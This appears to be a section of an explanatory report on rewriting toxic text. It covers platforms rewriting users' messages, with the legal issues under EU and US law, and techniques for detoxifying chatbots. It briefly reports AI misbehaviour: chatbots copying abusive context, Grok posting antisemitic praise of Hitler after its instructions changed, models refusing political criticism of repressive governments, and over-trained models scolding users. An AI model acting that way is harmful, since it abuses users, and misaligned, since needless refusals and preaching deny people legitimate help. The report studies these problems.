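A label helps only if it is specific. "Reworded for civility" could mean that the original contained a swear word or a death threat. Letting readers see the original helps only those who look at it, and few may do so. In Nextdoor's earlier trial, readers could switch from filtered comments to all comments, but they did so less than 1% of the times the option appeared. People might check more often when the hidden text was about them, but a platform shouldn't rely on that for their safety.

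A safer rule is not to rewrite threats. The platform could cover the message with a warning that it contains a threat and let the target decide when to read it, or whether to ask someone else to. The same rule makes sense for Sam's own software, because Sam agreed only to miss some insults and a threat may alert Sam to danger.

Rewriting can also hide a pattern across messages. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the man who told a singer to die also asked whether he had seen her in a white Jeep. If a platform had softened the death threats and left the polite question unchanged, he might have seemed less dangerous to her.

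### Lost evidence

Police and courts need the exact words of a message. A prosecutor can't use a version that says "Please stop talking" to show that the original was a threat. In Germany, where an insult can be a crime, prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, and a victim who saw only the rewritten message won't know there was an insult to report.

The platform has to keep the original message, with its time and sender, and give the target a simple way to obtain it, because labels and appeals don't preserve evidence. Storing abuse for long periods creates privacy risks, so the platform also needs a time limit and strict rules on access.

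When reader software rewrites a message, the original stays on the platform, but Sam may have no copy if the sender deletes it. A screenshot from Sam's browser would show the softened wording, and a defence lawyer could point out that the sender never wrote it. The software could save each original automatically and mark every altered message with a label that appears in screenshots.

### Censorship that nobody can see

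When a platform deletes a post, the writer can usually find out, and other people may notice the gap. A rewrite leaves no gap for them to notice, and the writer won't notice the change either if the platform still shows them their original post.

In *Outer Limits*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers can recognise altered posts. They showed 219 people two Reddit posts, either authentic or with the text, images and comments replaced. People who saw the altered posts were not significantly more likely to say that something seemed wrong, even if they had been warned about possible changes. The posts came from a humour forum and the test could have missed modest differences, so readers might do better with messages from people they know, but a platform couldn't count on them to catch its mistakes.

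Labels make individual changes visible if the platform applies them honestly, but they don't reveal a bias across thousands of changes, such as the tendency of some language models to push posts towards one side of a debate. Appeals don't reveal it either, because each writer knows only about their own post. Independent researchers would need a random sample of original posts and their rewrites to check whether the platform softens criticism of one party, religion or government more than another.

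### Does EU law require a platform to explain a rewrite?

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts their content for being illegal or breaking its terms. This duty applies to hosting services of every size, although Grüning and Katsaros describe it as a duty of large platforms.

Article 17 covers "any restrictions of the visibility" of content, including removal, disabling access and demotion. It doesn't mention rewriting, but the better reading is that a platform that rewrites a post has removed one text and published another, because nobody can see what the user wrote. A platform could argue that the rewritten post is still visible. However, Recital 55, part of the act's explanatory introduction, supports a broad reading by treating shadow banning (limiting a user's reach without their knowledge)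 as a restriction of visibility. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken Article 17 by restricting user Danny Mekić's visibility without properly explaining why.

Silently rewriting a message that breaks the rules would therefore probably be unlawful. The statement must identify the rule, explain the facts, say whether the platform used automated means and tell the user how to challenge the decision. Unless the platform is a small company, Article 20 also gives the user at least six months to complain, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint.

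The larger gap is with messages that break no rule. Roblox treats the original swear word as a violation, which fits Article 17. A platform that rewrote permitted but grumpy messages to make discussions more pleasant could argue that the article doesn't apply. Article 14 would still require it to describe its moderation tools in its terms, but users couldn't tell from a general description which of their messages it had changed.

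Article 17 wouldn't apply to software that Sam installed independently, because the platform would have imposed no restriction.

Rewriting might also make a platform liable for what a post says. The EU's Digital Services Act generally protects hosts from liability for users' illegal content that they don't know about. Recital 18 of the Act excludes information that the provider itself has developed, and a sentence written by the platform's language model seems to fit that description much better than an unaltered post does.

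### Could a rewrite cost a US platform its protection?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A platform that writes part of a message may therefore count as a provider of that message.

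Courts often use the material contribution test to decide whether a website that edits a user's message keeps its protection from liability. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. In an example close to text detoxification, the court said that a site that removes obscenity from a user's message keeps its protection if the edit is unrelated to the illegality. But the site loses that protection if it deletes "not" from a statement that someone did not steal an artwork, because the edit creates the libel.

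Applied to rewriting, the test gives different answers for different edits. The examples about the landlord are invented.

| Original | Rewrite | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Hurry tf up!" | "Hurry up!" | Protected, because the edit adds nothing unlawful |
| "My landlord is a bloody crook." | "My landlord is a crook." | Protected, because the accusation is still the user's |
| "My landlord is a bloody crook." | "My landlord has committed fraud." | At risk, because the platform turned a loose insult into an allegation of crime |

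The last rewrite is civil and fluent, and it might get a high similarity score, but it could be the most expensive of the three because it alleges fraud. US courts often treat name-calling as opinion, which can't be defamatory, but an allegation of fraud is a factual claim that the landlord can sue over.

In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that minor changes to someone else's email did not make the editor its author. In *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* (2022), the Fourth Circuit allowed a lawsuit to proceed against a company that had allegedly summarised criminal records in a misleading way. A language model's summary could mislead in the same way, but neither case involved a language model, so it is uncertain how they apply to automatic rewriting.

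A platform that fails the test loses Section 230 protection only for the content it helped to make unlawful. Even without that protection, the landlord would still have to prove defamation. Asking the writer to approve the wording reduces the risk of misquoting them but might not restore the protection, because the platform would still have helped to write the message.

The writer might also sue. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a case about altered quotations, the Supreme Court distinguished changes that materially alter a speaker's meaning from those that don't. Under that approach, removing a swear word would rarely matter, but attributing the opposite opinion to someone could if it damaged their reputation.

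The target of a concealed threat could argue that the platform should have warned them. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not block a claim that a website had failed to warn a user about known rapists. The target would still have to prove that the platform had a duty to warn, which may be difficult.

Makers of software for readers are in a somewhat better legal position, because another part of Section 230 protects companies that give people the technical means to restrict access to objectionable material. This protection clearly fits an extension that hides posts, but it fits one that rewrites them less well because the extension also supplies new text.

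### The Oversight Board's call for comments

On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, announced research into how platforms can use large language models for moderation while protecting free expression and reducing harm (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). The Board has invited public comments and plans to issue guidance for the whole industry. The subject is urgent for Meta because it plans to shift more of its review work from people to language models by the end of the year, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026).

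The Board had already found that language models refused requests for political criticism of repressive governments more than twice as often as requests for criticism of more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026). The Board calls this "censorship by proxy". It tested refusals, not rewrites, but a model that avoids criticising a government might also soften a user's criticism of it, and the user might notice that less easily than a refusal.

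CyberWell (2026), which monitors antisemitism online, warned about context in its response to the Board's call. The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* describes one of CyberWell's examples, in which commenters praised Hitler as "the half moustache guy" under a news post about the murder of Israeli embassy workers. Automated filters missed the comments because they assessed the text without the post above it. A rewriting system with the same limitation would miss them too.

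## Can rewriting keep a chatbot from producing abuse?

A chatbot's reply has no human author, so one of the main objections to rewriting people's messages, that it misquotes them, doesn't apply. Jin and colleagues suggested in 2022 that rewriting could keep chatbots from producing bad content. Developers do use it for this purpose, but mostly while training a model, before any user sees a reply.

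### Why chatbots were abusive

Early chatbots were abusive because they imitated people. Jin and colleagues cite *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020), which trained a model on 1.5 billion Reddit comments to predict each comment from the thread above it. If Reddit users often answer a clumsy suggestion with "This is a stupid plan and you are an idiot for backing it", a model that imitates them well will do the same.

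The researchers used a classifier to flag unsafe replies by people and by a small version of their model:

| Who replied | Flagged replies in Reddit threads | Flagged replies in friendly small talk |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.5% | 3.8% |
| Model trained on Reddit | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Same model after further training on politer conversations | 9.5% | 1.6% |

On Reddit the model was about as rude as the people it had learned from, and it brought some of that rudeness into small talk. Training on politer conversations, from crowd workers told not to use toxic language, helped a great deal, but Roller and colleagues warn that clean data alone wouldn't solve the problem. Such models tend to copy the language in a conversation, so a user who insults the chatbot may get an insult back.

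Models could also produce abuse without provocation. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested five language models on 100,000 sentences from the web, each cut in half. Each model continued each first half 25 times, and Perspective scored the results. When the first half was harmless, the chance of at least one toxic continuation ranged from 44% to 60%, depending on the model. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it was 48%. If every sentence carried the same risk, 48% would mean about 2.6% per attempt, far too high for a product with millions of users.

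Gehman and colleagues also examined the text GPT-2 was trained on. Perspective rated 4.3% of the documents toxic, and at least 4,000 had been shared on a white nationalist forum that Reddit later banned.

These results are dated, because current chatbots go through much more training after learning to predict text. But the results explain why developers don't rely on a single safeguard.

### Four places to intervene

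Developers can try to prevent abuse by changing the training data, the model's later training, the choice of each word as the model generates it, or the finished reply. Rewriting is possible at every stage.

| Stage | Without rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Remove toxic documents | Replace toxic passages with civil ones |
| Later training | Train on text that was civil to begin with | Train on replies the model has revised |
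| Word-by-word generation | Make toxic words less likely | Pause, revise the sentence and continue |
| Finished reply | Block it and show a stock answer | Show a civil version |

Gehman and colleagues compared several methods that don't use rewriting. Banning a list of rude words only reduced GPT-2's rate from 48% to 43%. Further training on about 150,000 non-toxic documents reduced it to 23%. A method called PPLM, which uses a classifier to steer the model at every word, reduced it to 17%, but took 14 seconds per output instead of 0.2. The 17% may also be too low, because the researchers collected only 10 outputs per sentence from PPLM to save time.

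Removing toxic documents before training has a different drawback, because it also discards the harmless text in them. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), the strictest filter left only 22% of the documents. Rewriting one ugly quotation in a long article would keep the rest of the article.

### Rewriting the training data

*Detoxification for LLM* describes a three-step way to do this. The first step is to prompt a language model with 3 billion parameters to turn a harmful text into an acceptable one.

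Second, a much smaller model, which the researchers have trained on hateful text, influences the choice of each word. This resembles MaRCo's use of an anti-expert, but the strength of the correction changes from word to word. If $\delta$ is the distance between the two models' predictions, the strength is

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}.$$

When the models agree, $\delta$ and $\alpha$ are both close to 0 and almost nothing changes. When $\delta$ is 1, $\alpha$ is about 0.41. The system selects the words that the hateful model favours most strongly compared with the main model, and selects more of them when $\alpha$ is high. It then lowers each selected word's score:

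$$s' = s_{\text{main}} - \alpha \, |s_{\text{hateful}}|.$$

Suppose the main model gives "stupid" a score of 6 and "bad" a score of 5, and the hateful model gives "stupid" a score of 8. If only "stupid" is selected for reduction, its score falls to $6 - 0.41 \times 8 = 2.7$, and "bad" becomes more likely than "stupid".

In the third step, the system writes 18 versions of each text and keeps the one with the best average of non-toxicity and similarity to the original.

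The researchers then further trained several existing models on 640 of the rewritten texts. The table shows the chance that a model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. The prompts came from ToxiGen, the collection of machine-written sentences about minorities, and covered the same kinds of hatred as the rewritten texts.

| Model | Before | Best earlier method tested | After training on rewritten texts |
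|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The paper's abstract gives a figure of 0.18 for GPT2-XL, down from 0.42 with the best earlier methods. The improvement over the untouched model is larger. The effect also extended to hatred of disabled people, which the rewritten texts didn't cover, with the figure for GPT2-XL falling from 0.40 to 0.19.

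This is a large effect for so few texts, but it doesn't show what cleaning a model's original training data would do. All of these models had already learned from ordinary web text, including toxic passages, before their brief corrective training on the 640 texts. Testing whether rewriting prevents the problem would require training a model from scratch on a rewritten collection, which would be far more expensive. The classifier Detoxify both helped choose the rewrites and scored the finished models, so some of the gain may be specific to that classifier.

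It is also unclear how much the elaborate second step helps. On GPT2-XL, texts from the prompt alone reduced the figure only to 0.48, and adding the hateful model reduced it to 0.26. But on LLaMA2-7B, an older, simpler way of contrasting two models reached 0.15, slightly better than the new method.

The models' writing got worse. LLaMA2-7B's output became much less natural as measured by perplexity, which rose from 7.5 to 18.4. GPT2-XL's output became more repetitive, with its score for distinct three-word sequences falling from 0.46 to 0.22. Most of the models also scored one to four percentage points lower on a general knowledge test.

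Some of the rewrites are also poor. In one of the paper's five examples, a claim, made with a slur, that Jews are in charge becomes "the Jews have taken control". The slur is gone, but a model trained on the rewrite still learns the conspiracy theory. Another rewrite turns a crude complaint about foreigners into a statement that they don't bother the writer. In a third, a wish to stab a family becomes a wish to "intervene harshly".

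When rewriting reverses an opinion, the error matters less here than in someone's social media post, because nobody will hold the original writer responsible for it. But the model could repeat a hateful claim to many people, so leaving one intact in civil language may matter more.

### Critique and revision

A developer can also let a model write a bad reply, have it improve the reply, and then train it on the improved version. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would comply with almost any request.

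1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke something harmful.
2. It criticises its answer according to a written principle, such as a request to find anything "racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal".
3. It rewrites the answer in light of the criticism.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it has four revisions, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.

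In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the first answer recommends an app. The critique is that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and the revised answer advises against breaking in.

This goes well beyond text detoxification. The first answer contains no rude words, so a system that only removed abuse would leave it unchanged. The revision also reverses the answer's point. That would be a serious error when rewriting a person's message, but it is the purpose here because the chatbot has no opinion that the revision needs to preserve.

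Bai and colleagues generated more than 730,000 revisions from 182,831 prompts. They trained a fresh model on these revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it helpful. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions raised the automatic harmlessness score further, but the helpfulness score fell.

The critiques were weaker than the revisions, and many were inaccurate or overstated. Large models did about as well when the researchers skipped the critique and asked only for a rewrite. The researchers kept the critiques because they might reveal some of the model's reasoning, but if they are often wrong, they may not reliably show why the model changed an answer.

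Training on revisions alone produced a model that was less harmful than one trained only to be helpful, but more harmful than one trained on people's judgements of harm. The paper's best results came from adding a second stage, in which a language model compared pairs of answers and training rewarded the kind it preferred. The model became less harmful than the one trained on people's judgements only after this stage.

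Too much of this second stage made the model preachy. It scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers. This resembles the excess politeness of some detoxified messages and probably has a similar cause, since the model had learned what earned a high score.

Anthropic still uses a version of the method. It published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and said that Claude uses the document to write training examples, including answers that fit its principles, and to rank possible answers. OpenAI had a related aim when it introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5. This approach, described in a 2025 paper, trains a model to give the most helpful answer the safety rules allow, whereas older models often had to either comply fully or refuse.

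### Self-reflective detoxification

*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) applies the same idea to toxic language and moves the rewriting into the middle of a reply. The model first writes freely and flags expressions in its own output as toxic. The most frequent ones, usually 50, become a list of warning signs.

The model then continues sentences from ToxiGen. Whenever it produces a word on the list, it stops and checks whether the sentence is toxic. If so, it rewrites the sentence and continues from the civil version. The list saves time because the model doesn't have to check every sentence.

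Each rewrite produces a pair, and the researchers use these pairs to train the model with a method called direct preference optimization. For a prompt $x$, a civil version $y_w$ and a toxic version $y_l$, training reduces

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training and $\pi_0$ the probability under the original model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the changes in probability count. At the start the two models are identical, so the value is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. If training doubles the probability of the civil version and halves the probability of the toxic one, then with $\beta = 1$ the value falls to $-\log 0.8 = 0.22$.

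The researchers trained four models on pairs from 20,000 prompts and tested them on 4,000 others. For comparison, they trained the same models on pairs from ParaDetox and DetoxLLM. These are the shares of toxic outputs according to Perspective:

| Model | Original | ParaDetox pairs | DetoxLLM pairs | The model's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
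| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

The original figures are far higher than an ordinary user of these safety-trained models would see, because the prompts were mostly hateful and the models were asked to continue them. The comparison with ParaDetox favours the models' own pairs, which came from the same collection as the test prompts. ParaDetox contains social media comments with mostly small edits, so it may prepare a model less well for this test without being worse in general.

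Even after training, Perspective gave each model's worst output a more than 90% chance of being toxic, but at most 0.02% of the rewritten sentences were rated toxic. The models could repair a toxic sentence when prompted to, but training only partly taught them to avoid toxicity in their first attempts. A developer who wanted the cleanest output might keep the checks running while the chatbot is in use, which would require extra computation.

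Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 60.5% to 63.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model's performance drops less when it is trained on its own writing than on text from another source, which would also explain why the ParaDetox and DetoxLLM pairs lowered both models' scores.

### Rewriting a finished reply, or blocking it

The older approach is to check the reply after the chatbot has written it. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), a classifier screens both the user's message and the chatbot's answer. If either seems unsafe, the chatbot apologises and says it isn't sure what to say, or suggests a new topic from a list of 1,087.

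This is simple, but the developer has to run a second model, which anyone who downloads the chatbot can remove. A classifier that flags too much also ruins the conversation. Xu, Ju and colleagues therefore tried building safe behaviour into the chatbot itself by replacing unsafe replies in its training data with changes of subject. In one example, the new reply to a rude remark about someone's looks is an offer to talk about paddleboarding.

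Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a plan and it drafts the reply "This is a stupid plan and you are an idiot for backing it." Blocking the reply protects the user from the insult but leaves them without advice. A rewrite such as "This is a bad plan, and I would advise against it" is more useful. But if the draft explains how to break into the neighbour's wifi, a rewrite that preserves its point still explains how to do it. The system would need to identify which drafts have a harmless point, which is also the difficulty with rewriting people's messages.

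A chatbot can also throw away a draft and write another, which a platform can't do with a person's message. Welbl and colleagues had a model write up to four continuations and stop as soon as a classifier rated one as almost certainly harmless. After non-toxic prompts, this reduced the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 attempts from 44% to 5%. Nobody needs the first draft preserved, so writing a new one will often be simpler than carefully rewriting it, and won't carry over the old draft's errors.

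Rewriting a finished reply is also slow. Most chatbots show each word as the model produces it, but software that rewrites the whole reply has to hold it back until the end. If a reply takes six seconds to write and another six to rewrite, the user waits twelve seconds to see anything. Blocking can start before the reply is finished, though the user may already have read the beginning.

Developers have found compromises between checking text and showing it quickly. Microsoft's documentation for the Azure OpenAI service describes a default mode that holds back short stretches of text while filters check them, and a faster mode that shows text immediately but may cut it off later. In a 2025 paper on "constitutional classifiers", Anthropic describes a classifier that reads the answer as it appears and can stop it at any word. Using the classifier took 23.7% more computing power and led to the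 refusal of an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Anthropic built it mainly to block answers about dangerous weapons, rather than insults.

Neither Anthropic's paper nor OpenAI's on safe completions describes a step that rewords an abusive reply after the model has written it. Tools for this exist, such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, free software for controlling chatbots that lets a developer reject a finished reply or alter it, for example by removing private data. For abuse, the large developers seem to prefer a model that rarely writes insults and a filter that blocks the rest. This makes sense if insults are rare, because a rewriting step would delay every reply for a check that almost none of them needed.

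### Grok in July 2025

None of this training helps much if a developer then instructs the chatbot to behave badly. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted a series of antisemitic replies. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

A few days later, xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code around the model, not the model itself. Outdated instructions had been active for about 16 hours. They told Grok to say what it thought without worrying about offending politically correct people, and to match the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI said these instructions led Grok to echo users' extremist posts.

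This is the company's own account, but it fits Roller and colleagues' warning five years earlier that a model will copy an abusive context. It also shows the limits of the model's training, since a few sentences of instructions were enough to make it produce abuse.

Rewriting the finished replies would have been a poor remedy, because a faithful rewrite of praise for Hitler would still praise him, only more politely. Blocking the replies with a filter or testing the instructions before using them would have worked better.

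### Worse service for minorities

Making a model less toxic can also make it worse at handling text by or about minorities. Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). Detoxifying the model with PPLM raised its perplexity (lower is better) 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in the English typical of white Americans and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

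Stronger settings widened the gap. The original GPT-2 was already about three times worse on African American English than on the same tweets in white-aligned English. With the strongest setting of another method, it was almost 400 times worse. Crowd workers also found that the detoxified models were more likely to go off topic when a prompt was in African American English.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace this to toxicity data that is biased against the dialect of minority groups and against mentions of those groups. A model that learns from such data to avoid toxicity also learns to avoid the dialect and mentions of the groups.

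Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method, training models on data from which they had removed toxic documents. The ordinary model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about the women. Filtering also worsened predictions more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans, and more for African American English than for white-aligned English.

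The classifier also became less reliable. When it confidently labeled a strongly detoxified model's output as toxic, human raters usually disagreed. Among one filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might remove little real abuse and a lot of harmless text about gay people.

Choosing the best of several outputs seems to avoid this problem, but the measurement is misleading. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts at least a share $\epsilon$ of outputs, the average prediction error per word piece can rise by no more than

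$$-\frac{\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

for a text of $n$ pieces. With one output in four accepted and a text of 100 pieces, the limit is 0.014, which is tiny. A filter could reject every text about women and the measure would barely change.

Rewriting might do better than filtering, because it keeps documents about minorities in the training data. But a rewriter can remove the mention of the minority. This happens in two of the five examples in *Detoxification for LLM*: an abusive sentence about a Muslim family becomes one about a family, and a remark about noisy black women no longer mentions that they are black. Five examples are too few to show how common this is.

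Newer work partly repeats the finding. Mire and colleagues found that reward models are biased against the dialect, and this bias affects a later stage of training, the one that shapes how a chatbot answers. However, neither *Detoxification for LLM* nor the main tests by Zhang and colleagues measure how well the detoxified models handle the dialect. A stable score on a general knowledge test doesn't show this either, because the questions are in standard English.

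There is also some evidence against cleaning the training data too thoroughly. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained small models on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. A moderate amount of 4chan text made the models more toxic at first but easier to correct afterwards, apparently because they had learned to represent toxicity more distinctly. If this also holds for large models, developers may do better to include some abuse in the training data and then train the model not to produce it.
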